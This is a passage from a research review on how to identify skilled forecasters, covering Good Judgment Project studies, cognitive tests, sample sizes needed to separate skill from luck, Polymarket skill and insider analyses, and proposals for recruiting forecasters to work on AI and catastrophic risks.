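| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Pattern-completion test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Resisting obvious but wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | −0.15 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | −0.10 |

Tetlock distinguishes "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. People's ratings of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict their forecasting accuracy.

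Mellers and colleagues consider how well an employer could predict a forecaster's accuracy. Before hiring, the employer would have only test results, and the best combination of these correlated with accuracy at 0.31. After hiring, the employer could also observe how often forecasters updated their forecasts and how long they deliberated, and these two habits alone gave a correlation of 0.54. Adding the test results, training and teamwork raised it to 0.64. The three sets of measures account for about 10%, 29% and 41% of the differences in accuracy (the squares of the correlations). These figures would be somewhat lower for a new group of people, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same data they used to assess it.

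*Updates.* Frequent updating was the strongest signal in that study, but organisers should use it with care. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the number of updates no longer predicted accuracy, while ability, training and teamwork still did. This suggests that updaters did well mainly by following events closely. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) lists a habit of revising in small steps among the predictors of accuracy. Someone who moves from 40% to 45% to 52% as news arrives is a better prospect than someone who jumps from 40% to 90%, but candidates can easily fake this habit once they know recruiters look for it.

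*Written reasons.* Forecasters on many platforms write a short explanation of each forecast. Organisers can analyse these with software, for example to look for comparison classes, which did well in the training study. Readers can judge an explanation immediately, so explanations are one of the few signals available for a question that won't resolve until 2040. However, readers may reward people for writing well rather than forecasting well.

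A "proxy score" measures a forecaster's agreement with others by using the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome, which nobody knows yet. If the crowd's forecast is 70%, someone who says 75% gets a proxy score of 2 × (0.75 − 0.70)² = 0.005, and someone who says 30% gets 2 × (0.30 − 0.70)² = 0.32. This can work because the expected Brier score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)², where p is the true probability and f is the forecast, and only the second term depends on f. A proxy score estimates that term by substituting the crowd's forecast for p, and it isn't affected by the luck of a single yes-or-no outcome.

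The method therefore depends on how accurate the crowd is. Organisers can improve it by giving more weight to people with good records, so that a newcomer's score depends on agreement with proven forecasters. But someone who is right when almost everyone else is wrong will get a terrible proxy score until the question resolves. Proxy scores are probably fine for filtering thousands of applicants on ordinary questions, but a poor way to find people who can predict surprising events.

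Cognitive tests given before a tournament predict forecasting accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in two seasons of tournament data. The most impressive results come from *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 170 people on Facebook, gave them tests that produced 20 scores, and asked them to forecast 15 quantities in economics, politics and entertainment. The average test score correlated with forecasting error at −0.70. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about −0.67.

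The full battery took about 103 minutes. A 17-minute selection of the tests still achieved a correlation of −0.61, and a 38-minute selection achieved −0.67. One of the most useful tests measured "denominator neglect", the tendency to prefer, for example, nine chances in 100 to one chance in ten because nine is a bigger number than one. That test takes two or three minutes, and its scores alone had a correlation of more than 0.5 with accuracy.

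An adaptive test chooses each person's next task based on their performance so far, as some university entrance exams do. Merkle and colleagues simulated one using data they had already collected. It gave almost everyone the tasks in a similar order, so an organiser could use a fixed order and lose little.

Tests did much better here than in the Good Judgment Project, where the best single test reached only −0.23. One likely reason is that the project's volunteers were already unusually able. They scored about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and a test cannot separate people when nearly all of them do well on it. The tasks also differed. Merkle and colleagues' participants estimated future values of quantities such as economic statistics, which is closer to a maths test than judging whether a dictator will fall, and they did not spend months updating their forecasts.

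If abilities follow a bell curve, applicants who score in the top tenth on a test that correlates 0.61 with forecasting skill will forecast about 1.07 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.23, the gain is only 0.40. Merkle and colleagues also found that their tests were generally more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones. Such tests look like a cheap way to reduce 10,000 applicants to 1,000, but telling exceptional forecasters from very good ones still requires a track record.

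### How many questions does it take?

Even a very good forecaster can do badly on any one question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in previous four-month periods, and sensibly lowered the figure as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored an average of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 average for untrained people working alone.

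A simple calculation shows how many questions are needed to outweigh such luck. Suppose that one person's average Brier score is 0.05 better than another's, and that the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. These are illustrative figures. With n questions, a 95% interval around the average difference extends 1.96 × 0.3/√n in each direction. It excludes zero when this is less than 0.05:

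n = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 138

The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks, because halving the gap quadruples the number of questions.

| Gap in average Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 35 |
| 0.05 | about 138 |
| 0.02 | about 864 |
| 0.01 | about 3,457 |

At about 100 questions a year, it would take around 17 months to establish a gap of 0.05 between two forecasters, and nearly nine years to establish a gap of 0.02. Both forecasters would also have to answer every question, but the 743 forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study attempted an average of only 121 in two years.

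The formula is optimistic in some ways. If the real gap is 0.05, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, so 138 questions give only an even chance of a clear result. An 80% chance takes about 283 questions. The formula also treats the questions as independent, but ten questions about whether Greece will leave the euro may provide little more information than one. Finally, it assumes that the two people being compared were chosen in advance. An organiser who picks the best 60 out of 2,000 people will always pick some who were merely lucky, which may be why about 30% of superforecasters lost the title each year.

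Groups are much easier to tell apart than individuals, because averaging hundreds of scores cancels out good and bad luck. This is how the project could detect a training effect of 0.02 to 0.05 and identify a promising group of 100 people after only 25 questions. A recruiter can therefore be fairly confident that a shortlist is better than the pool it came from long before she knows who on it is best.

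The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose one person always gives a certain kind of disaster a 1% chance and another always gives it 0.1%. Each time the disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.000002, a difference too small to notice on a normal leaderboard. Yet the two forecasts could lead a government to spend very different amounts on prevention. If 1% is correct, there is a 5% chance that no disaster will occur across 299 unrelated questions of this kind. So an organiser would need about 300 such questions, without a single disaster, to have reasonably strong evidence that 1% is too high.

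An organiser can ask 138 questions about 2040 today, but nobody can score the answers until then. Anyone who wants long-range forecasters now has to choose them by their short-range records, or by signals such as tests and written reasons, which have been validated only on short-range questions.

### How far to trust the evidence

The volunteers in these studies were unusual. They all had degrees, 83% were men, and they were willing to spend months answering questions about foreign politics for very little money. Some analyses narrowed the group further by dropping people who had answered too few questions. In Chang and colleagues' first-season data, 152 untrained people remained, but only 119 and 113 from the two training courses. If the courses put off less committed people, those who stayed would look better even if they had learned nothing. However, the 2014 analysis included nearly all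 the participants in prediction polls and also found that training helped, so selective dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Self-selection limits some uses of these results more than others. The results should apply fairly well to a scheme that recruits forecasters, since it will attract keen, educated volunteers like the participants studied. They are a poor guide to what would happen if a ministry made all its staff take the course.

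The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. Within that range, people who were good at shorter-term questions tended to be good at longer-term ones, and skill also carried over between regions of the world. This is some reason to expect skill to extend a little further into the future, but it is weak support for trusting the same people about 2050, when they would have far fewer useful precedents and no feedback along the way. We would need separate evidence to know whether the skill carries over to AI.

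Mellers and Tetlock, who co-wrote most of the central studies, also have a commercial interest in superforecasters. The 2014 paper and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* both declare no conflicts of interest, but the two later founded Good Judgment Inc. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, date the company to 2015 and list the World Economic Forum and investment banks among its clients. The paper on adaptive tests has six authors, five of whom, including Tetlock, belong to the Forecasting Research Institute.

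The tournament's design gives some protection against bias, because IARPA chose the questions and judged five competing teams by the same measure. The project could not have won by picking convenient questions. The design gives less protection against bias in the researchers' explanation of why they won. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit finding talent, training, teamwork, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts, but IARPA's scoring could not separate their effects.

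Results from other tournaments are therefore especially valuable. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions that in CSET Foretell, a tournament run by a Georgetown University think tank, a team that included one of the article's writers achieved a relative Brier score four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team. One result could be luck, and the writers say their own experience has convinced them that superforecasting is real. Still, the result suggests that the label is less reliable when another organiser awards it, perhaps after fewer questions.

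## Do prediction markets reveal who is skilled?

Prediction markets reveal some forecasting skill, but a season of trading identifies good forecasters less reliably than a season of scored probability forecasts. Profits on today's large real-money markets are even harder to interpret, because people and programs can also earn them through arbitrage, well-placed orders or inside information. The best controlled evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran play-money markets and prediction polls side by side for three seasons.

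### Elite crowds were better in markets and polls

In the project's fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared four groups on the same 136 questions. Two groups were superforecasters and two were ordinary participants. In each pair, one group traded in a market that used Hanson's automated program, and the other submitted probabilities in teams. The table shows the Brier score of each group's combined forecast.

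| System | Ordinary participants | Superforecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

Across markets and polls, using superforecasters cut the Brier score by about 0.045, or 21%. The difference between markets and polls was a third as large and not statistically significant. Crowds of superforecasters were no better calibrated than ordinary crowds, so their advantage came entirely from discrimination.

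An organiser doesn't need many superforecasters. A simple average of the forecasts from just two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people) had a typical score of 0.176, compared with 0.228 for more than 300 ordinary team members (lower is better). However, this depends on superforecasters' unusual diligence, as they answered more than 70% of the questions on average. Hanson, who argues against elite-only public markets on Overcoming Bias, does not dispute these results.

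The project randomly assigned ordinary participants to markets or polls, but let superforecasters choose. Of the 107 who had already spent a season in the elite teams, 85 chose to stay in polls. Newly promoted superforecasters mostly stayed in the system they came from, and all 82 who had qualified as traders went into the elite market. The polls therefore had most of the veterans, which may have slightly inflated their accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that this changed the result, since relative scores would have had to shift by about 25% for the elite market to come out significantly ahead. The near-tie among the randomly assigned ordinary participants also suggests that the choice between markets and polls matters much less than who takes part.

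### One season of trading is a weak signal

An organiser who wants to use an elite crowd first has to find out who belongs in it. Atanasov and colleagues ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score, then measured test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that one season's ranking did not help predict the next.

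| Seasons compared | Markets | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.25 (237 people) | 0.37 (412 people) |
| Third and fourth | 0.18 (508 people) | 0.44 (244 people) |
| Combined | 0.20 (591 people) | 0.38 (549 people) |

These correlations show how far an impressive result is likely to fall back towards the average. If performance follows a bell curve, the best guess for next season is this season's distance from the average multiplied by the correlation:

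expected position next season = correlation × position this season

Someone who finishes two standard deviations above average is ahead of about 98% of participants. If she did this in a market, we should expect her to finish 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 standard deviations above average next season, ahead of about 66% of participants. If she did it in a poll, we should expect her to finish 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 78%. The trader has roughly a 34% chance of finishing below average next season, compared with 21% for the poll participant.

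Watching traders for more seasons would make their ranking more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is standard in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of a ranking based on k seasons as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one season. If r is 0.20, reaching 0.38 takes about two and a half seasons. A recruiter would therefore have to watch traders for almost two years to rank them as reliably as she could rank poll participants after one nine-month season.

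Earnings are probably less reliable because one large bet can determine a trader's result for the whole season. A change in the project's markets may also have lowered the market correlation. All the traders used an order book in the second season and all used the automated program in the fourth, so some had to learn a new way of trading between the seasons being compared.

Both correlations probably understate how stable rankings were across the whole pool, because the researchers left out superforecasters, the people who reached the top 2%. Many of them stayed near the top the following year, so including them would have made rankings look more stable. It is unclear whether the exclusion affects markets or polls more. The analysis also left out people who dropped out or switched systems.

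### Why promoted traders did as well as anyone

In the third season, all the superforecasters worked together in team polls. Twenty-one of them had qualified through their earnings as traders. Their average Brier score was 0.005 better than that of people who had qualified while forecasting alone and 0.002 better than that of people from ordinary teams, but neither difference was significant. The researchers had expected the traders to do worse than both groups, because making money in a market takes some skills that are useless in a poll. Only superforecasters returning for another year stood out, with scores 0.025 better than those of people who had qualified alone.

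Markets produced less reliable rankings but equally good recruits, partly because luck affects the market correlation twice, once in each season's earnings. After promotion, the traders were scored on their probabilities, where luck matters less. In the simplest statistical model, the same lasting skill drives both seasons, and the correlation between one season's result and that skill is the square root of the correlation between seasons. The correlation between seasons was 0.20 for earnings and 0.38 for Brier scores, so the correlations with skill are about 0.45 and 0.62, a smaller gap.

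The project also promoted only extreme performers. On a bell curve, the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Under the same model, the promoted traders would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in real skill and people promoted from polls about 1.5, so both groups would be very good.

With only 21 traders, the study could easily have missed such a gap. A 95% interval for their difference from the solo forecasters runs from about 0.023 better to 0.013 worse, and a deficit of 0.013 would be half the size of the returning superforecasters' advantage. The former traders had also joined teams of excellent forecasters who shared news and arguments, which presumably brought everyone's scores closer together.

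Atanasov and colleagues conclude that markets and polls are about equally effective at identifying elite forecasters. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on promotions, but 21 people are too few to establish it firmly. Their practical advice is more cautious, suggesting that a manager starting from scratch who wants to identify accurate people, as well as get accurate forecasts, may be better served by a poll.

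### The skilled minority on Polymarket

Polymarket has far more traders than the Good Judgment Project had, and they risk real money instead of only play money. Roberto Gomez-Cram, who teaches finance at London Business School, and three colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts that traded about $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram says about 3% of accounts earn persistent profits and cause most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The other accounts make most of the trades but don't improve accuracy, and their losses fund the informed minority's profits.

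*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how the team separated skill from luck. For each account, they kept the events, contracts, prices, amounts and times of every trade, but randomly chose whether the account had bought or sold. They made this choice once per event, so that related bets such as "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" changed direction together. They repeated the process 10,000 times and classed an account as a "skilled winner" if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

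Suppose an account trades in ten events and wins or loses $100 on each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of directions. Only 11 of them give nine or more wins, so an account that wins nine times is in the top 1.1% and counts as skilled. One that wins eight times is in the top 5.5% and just misses the cutoff. Suppose another account makes $9,000 on one event and loses $10 on each of the other nine. It wins the large bet in half of the combinations, and all of those do at least as well as its actual result. The test therefore classes this account as lucky, however large the profit.

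The team classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners. Another 29% were "lucky winners", whose profits the test could not distinguish from chance. About two-thirds of accounts had lost money. The lucky winners took 69% of all gains on the platform. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Someone who recruited from the top of Polymarket's earnings table would therefore mostly get people who may just have been lucky.

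The 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself because, among accounts with enough trades to test, a 5% threshold wrongly classes about one in twenty unskilled ones as skilled. Persistence is better evidence. The team classified accounts using a random subset of events, then retested those accounts on the remaining events. Of the accounts first classed as skilled, 44% were classed as skilled again. According to Nechepurenko, the equivalent figure in published research on mutual-fund managers is about 10%.

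This is strong evidence that some accounts repeatedly do something that others don't. But the team chose the events at random, so both sets came from the same period. A trader who found a profitable trick in 2024 could pass both tests even if the trick stopped working in 2025. The Good Judgment Project's correlations come from a harder test, which compares one season with the next.

Studies that follow Polymarket accounts forward in time have found weaker persistence. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million trades and found that performance persisted modestly from month to month. They warn that this may be due to sample selection rather than skill, which could happen if, for example, unsuccessful traders quit and so drop out of the data.

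*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) tracked 1,101 promising accounts from week to week. Accounts that made a profit one week had 2.63 times higher odds of making one the next. Knowing an account's recent profit and activity improved the Brier score of predictions about whether it would profit the next week by 8.6%. Removing weeks with no profit or loss reduced that improvement to less than 1%, so much of the apparent persistence may have come from idle accounts, which are easy to predict because they stay idle. Several weeks is also a short time in which to look for lasting skill.

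### What are the skilled accounts good at?

Nechepurenko objects that the "skilled" class mixes people who have little in common. A sports bettor may read injury news faster, a cryptocurrency analyst may watch large transfers, and a weather modeller may run better simulations. An arbitrageur exploits price differences, and an insider may know what a government is about to do. Sports accounted for 35% of Polymarket's volume in the study, politics for 36% and cryptocurrency for 19%. Nechepurenko wants separate figures for skill in each category. To his knowledge, the team has not released its classification of individual accounts, so his objection is hard for anyone outside the team to check.

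The objection is right. Suppose an arbitrageur buys both "yes" and "no" for a total of $0.97 in each of ten events, guaranteeing a profit of $0.03 per event. In any event where the test reverses her trades, she loses $0.03 instead. Her real result is therefore the best of the 1,024 possible combinations of original and reversed trades. Unless the researchers set her aside as a market maker, the test rates her as highly skilled even though she hasn't made a forecast.

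As Nechepurenko describes it, the test also seems too generous to people who buy near-certain contracts. Someone who buys ten unrelated, fairly priced contracts at $0.95 each has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of winning all ten. If she does, the test will class her as skilled for the same reason as the arbitrageur. She has the same chance of passing again if she repeats the strategy on another ten events, so some of the 44% persistence could come from traders who keep buying near-certain contracts. The problem gets smaller over hundreds of events, because each loss wipes out the profit from 19 wins.

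Buying at high prices is common among accounts that look successful. Of the 587 accounts whose prices Jia and Sun could analyse, 252 fell into a group whose members typically made almost half their purchases at $0.90 or more. Tests for skill are also sensitive to their assumptions. In Jia and Sun's simulations, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts identified as skilled were false discoveries when the test treated related events as independent, compared with 0.6% or less when it allowed for the links between events.

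Many winners make their money by trading at good prices. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accept whatever price is available. According to an abstract reproduced in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, automated traders picked the winning side only 49.9% of the time but made $133 million, while ordinary retail traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. The abstract concludes that execution, not forecasting, determines who profits.

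That conclusion goes a bit too far, because how often someone picks the winning side is a poor measure of forecasting skill. Someone who buys contracts for $0.10 that pay out 20% of the time loses four bets out of five, but she is right that the market's probabilities are too low. Her profit comes from both a good forecast and a good price. Still, the figures show that traders can make a lot of money without being right more often than other people.

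Forecasters can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) examines why, using thousands of archived AI forecasts to test different ways of turning probabilities into bets. Only one reliably converted accuracy into profit. A recruiter who looks only at earnings will miss good forecasters who don't know how much to bet.

*Knowing whether and knowing when.* *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) is the most useful attempt to separate different kinds of skill. It covers 491,000 Polymarket accounts that bet on whether geopolitical events would happen by various deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract for a strike by that date cost $0.20, and a contract for a strike by the end of the year cost $0.75. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year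 and, if one came by then, about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by 28 February.

Fan and colleagues used this to split each trader's profit in two:

profit per contract = G(Y − π) + Y(y − G)

Here π is the price of the contract with the last deadline, and G is the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline if it happens at all. Y is 1 if the event happens by the last deadline, and y is 1 if it happens by the earlier one. Someone who bought the February contract at $0.20 made $0.80. About $0.07 of this (0.27 × (1 − 0.75)) came from being right that there would be a strike, and about $0.73 (1 − 0.27) came from being right about the date. Someone who bought the December contract made $0.25, all from being right that there would be a strike.

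The researchers then applied the random-direction test to each part.

| Accounts that bet on | Skill tested | Passed at the 5% level | Estimated share with real skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 series of deadlines | Whether | 5.0% | 0% |
| At least 5 series of deadlines | When | 7.8% | 1.4–3.8% |
| At least 10 series of deadlines | Whether | 6.3% | 1.6–1.7% |
| At least 10 series of deadlines | When | 12.7% | 7.0–10.7% |

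Luck alone would put about 5% in the third column, so there is almost no sign of skill at judging whether events will happen, except among the most active accounts. Skill at timing is more common and persists to some extent. Of the accounts that passed the timing test in the first half of the data, 22.5% passed again in the second half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. On the test of judging whether events will happen, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%, so a few accounts may have that skill too.

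Even the timing profits may not come from foresight. The successful accounts posted their own offers in 62% of their trading, compared with 36% for others, so they may have been getting better prices. When Fan and colleagues added these accounts' recent trades to a model based on current prices, its predictions of whether an event would happen within three days did not improve. The data cover only 45 conflicts and similar storylines, so these estimates could change as more events resolve. So far, they give little support to the idea that a recruiter could search Polymarket's records and find many people with exceptional geopolitical judgment.

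### Insiders, bots and hidden owners

Inside information can also produce an impressive record. The soldier accused of trading on a secret operation against Nicolás Maduro allegedly made about $410,000 from 13 trades. A recruiter who saw only those trades might have mistaken the soldier for a highly skilled analyst of Venezuela.

The test used by Gomez-Cram's team filters out most people like this, because it needs a record of at least ten events. The team studied three suspicious accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal, and the test classed them all as lucky winners. To look for insiders, the team separately flagged accounts that were opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event and then stopped, and had traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The median profit of the 1,950 flagged accounts was $2,758. Nechepurenko points out that curious newcomers,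 people farming promotional rewards and ordinary traders who use a new account for each event could also fit this pattern.

Insiders can also distort the records of people who are not insiders. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, a very high rate for such bets. The group's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that accounts with insider-like patterns bet first in markets on major military events, and that large traders and bots followed them and took most of the profit. Polymarket's public records make it possible to copy these bets, and someone who does so well can build a long and varied record that would pass a test for skill.

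How much insider trading matters depends on the market's subject. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' success. Digital Today reports that suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as other traders, but that Gomez-Cram's team considered them too concentrated in particular events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. Insiders are therefore a small problem for studying Polymarket as a whole, but could be a large one for hiring forecasters from its military markets. Markets on AI companies' decisions seem similarly vulnerable, since hundreds of employees may know when a model will be released.

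Pseudonymous accounts cause another problem because, as Fan and colleagues note, one person can trade from several of them. If someone with no skill opens ten accounts and makes different random bets with each, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If one does, she can show it to an employer without mentioning the other nine.

An account's owner may also have left the trading to a program. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 11% of the Polymarket accounts it analysed made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. In one group of 107 accounts that Jia and Sun identified, the typical account made 1,076 trades a day. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that 0.2% of users accounted for 79% of trading in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. These users each made more than 5,000 trades in about a month, and as a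 group they had the highest returns.

A profitable bot is evidence that its maker is good at programming, statistics or finding weaknesses in a market, and an AI organisation might well want to hire her. But her trading record is little evidence of how well she would judge a question with no data feed and no crowd to trade against.

### Do trivial markets help?

Marcus Abramovitch, a critic of spending on forecasting, claims there is no evidence that trivial markets sharpen people's skills or identify good forecasters. This is a serious challenge to defenders of prediction markets, who sometimes argue that bets on sport or celebrities are useful practice and draw in talented people who will later forecast more important things.

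Abramovitch's claim about identifying forecasters is too strong if it covers markets in general. The Good Judgment Project's markets, whose questions covered geopolitics, economics and public health, did find people who went on to forecast well. The claim is more plausible for trivial markets. The Polymarket studies include a huge number of bets on sport and cryptocurrency and show that some accounts keep winning, but they do not show that the owners of those accounts are good at forecasting anything else. None of the studies took people with good records on trivial questions and tested them on serious ones.

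There is also little evidence that trivial markets sharpen skills. On Kalshi, the people who traded most in the 2024 election markets had the best returns, and people who made a single trade had the worst. This could mean that people learn by trading, but professionals also trade more than casual users from the start. To show learning, a study would have to follow the same people over time and account for losers' tendency to leave. The Good Judgment Project followed untrained people from one year to the next and found no clear improvement, even on serious questions with proper scores.

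The best argument for trivial markets is that they give quick and plentiful feedback. A sports bettor can see hundreds of results in a few weeks, while someone who forecasts AI policy may wait years for as many. So many results would make it much easier to separate skill from luck, and general habits such as avoiding overconfidence might carry over to forecasting AI. But much of the skill in sports betting seems to be knowing the sport and reacting quickly, which would be of little use there.

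Organisers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating, on a larger scale, what the Good Judgment Project did with its 21 promoted traders. They could invite a few hundred successful sports traders and a similar number of average ones to a prediction poll on AI, then compare the two groups' Brier scores. If the successful traders did better, trivial markets would be a useful place to look for candidates.

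## How would skilled forecasters be recruited for AI and other catastrophic risks?

Most schemes for recruiting good forecasters to work on catastrophic risks start with a large open contest and offer the best entrants a job or a place on a team. The proposals differ on whether that team should forecast, choose grants, watch for emergencies or recommend policies. Existing programmes are far smaller than the proposed ones and mostly offer part-time forecasting or jobs in finance.

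### Tournaments that train and vet people

Zhang (2022), in *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, proposed using public forecasting tournaments to train and identify talent. Linch Zhang was then at Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about existential risks such as human extinction. Large numbers of people would enter tournaments on short-range questions and learn by taking part. Those with the best scores could then become professional forecasters or move into research or grantmaking.

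Moving skilled forecasters into other work depends on the hypothesis that great short-range forecasters are more likely to be great at long-range forecasting, evaluating research and choosing grants. Zhang "somewhat" shares this hypothesis but offers no data for it. It is plausible, because the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters tended to be intelligent and hard-working, which helps in most jobs. But a researcher also has to come up with ideas, and Zhang thinks forecasters are most useful on questions that call for evaluating things rather than inventing them.

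A funder could test part of the hypothesis with another of Zhang's suggestions. Before making a grant, it would ask forecasters to predict how much a panel of evaluators would say, five years later, that the project had reduced existential risk. If tournament winners predicted the panel's verdicts better than ordinary grantmakers did, that would be good evidence for hiring the winners. However, the panel's verdicts would also be guesses, so the test would partly measure skill at predicting those guesses. Zhang thought neither the software nor the standards for such evaluations were ready.

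### An early-warning centre

Zhang's companion post, *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, describes a centre of 50 to 1,000 people where the winners could work. It would resemble a hedge fund but turn data into private forecasts instead of trades. It could recruit by hiring people who are good at maths puzzles, as hedge funds do, by approaching people with strong records in tournaments and markets, or eventually by using psychological tests designed for forecasters. Most of the staff would build data systems, follow the news, write precise questions and talk to the people who use the forecasts, rather than forecast themselves.

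Zhang illustrates the work with a pandemic:

1. A "cold team" reviews every question once every 3 to 12 months, including the chance that a disease with a 100% fatality rate spreads in the next year.
2. A "signal team" watches for changes, such as an unusual number of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.
3. A "hot team" updates the forecasts within 24 hours of a new signal.
4. If the probability passes a threshold set in advance, the centre alerts trusted decision-makers, such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or a crisis unit of its own.

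Zhang hopes this would give a few weeks' warning. The threshold would be hard to choose, since a centre that raises the alarm whenever a well-calibrated forecast reaches 5% will be wrong about 19 times in 20. That could still be worthwhile for an extinction-level threat, but only if people keep responding after repeated false alarms.

The plan is vaguer for AI. Zhang admitted in 2022 that nobody knew which warning signs to watch, and suggested building the organisation while researchers identified them. One commenter asked what useful things people could do with a few weeks' notice, and how valuable those would be. Zhang conceded that the post argued from a single extended hypothetical. In a pandemic, people could isolate themselves and warn officials. A few weeks' notice of a dangerous AI system seems useful mainly if someone who hears the warning can delay the system.

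Zhang thinks prediction markets waste effort when fewer than about 1,000 people take part, because many traders research the same thing separately. A private centre can also keep dangerous information secret, and it lets altruistic people keep an "epistemic edge" over everyone else.

That last reason comes from a general worry that forecasting helps people achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. Training the public may help average forecasters more than the best ones, so altruists who already practise forecasting would lose some of their advantage. Zhang thought there was only about a 60% chance that spreading these skills through society is good on balance. A commenter on the same post put the chance at 80–90%, and suggested that it depends partly on how much altruists have to cooperate with other institutions to reduce the risks. If they need a government to act, they benefit when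 its officials reason well. Someone warned in reply that officials who hear that AI is powerful and likely to cause doom may remember only that it is powerful.

The worry is a stronger argument against mass training than against hiring a small team for a particular purpose. But even members of a small team can leave and take their skills elsewhere. A centre that keeps all its work secret also prevents outsiders from checking its record.

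### Contests that reward more than accuracy

Accurate forecasts are useless if the questions don't matter or nobody understands the answers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed "second-generation" tournaments that would also reward people for finding early-warning signs, asking good questions, writing persuasive explanations and identifying useful policies. Entrants would include both superforecasters and subject specialists, because they thought nobody yet knew which mix would do best.

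Most of these contributions have no outcome to score them against, and forecasts about 2050 have none yet. Under a proposed solution called "reciprocal scoring", organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict another's median forecast. A team can then learn within days how well it predicted its rivals' view of an engineered pandemic 25 years away. The method is meant to make a team's best strategy to work out the right answer and assume that the other team is doing the same. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasts made this way were often as accurate as direct forecasts of the outcome, at least in the short run. But like the proxy scores used to filter applicants, reciprocal scoring penalises a forecaster who is the only one to see a mistake that everyone else makes.

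*Questions and warning signs.* Each team would build a tree that connects events in the next few years to a catastrophe decades away. In one illustrative tree, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, forecasters give a 45% chance that global economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045. If it doesn't, they give 10%. Later branches ask about an AI catastrophe by 2070. The researchers measure how informative a question is as follows:

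evidence ratio = difference between the average forecasts on the two branches / average spread of forecasts within each branch

The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and a small constant prevents division by zero. If the spread were 10 percentage points on each branch, the programming question would have a ratio of about 35/10 = 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would have a ratio of about zero, because the answer wouldn't change anyone's forecast of economic growth. The measure is a sensible way to reject irrelevant questions, but it gives high scores to questions that forecasters believe are informative, so a group with a shared but mistaken theory of AI could produce a tree with high ratios.

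*Explanations.* Teams would show each other their reasons and earn points when these made the other team more accurate:

persuasiveness = (old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster moves from 30% to 50% after reading an explanation. The explanation's writer earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.16 if it doesn't. Over many questions, this rewards people who persuade others of things that turn out to be true, which is close to what an adviser needs to do. However, it only works on questions that resolve.

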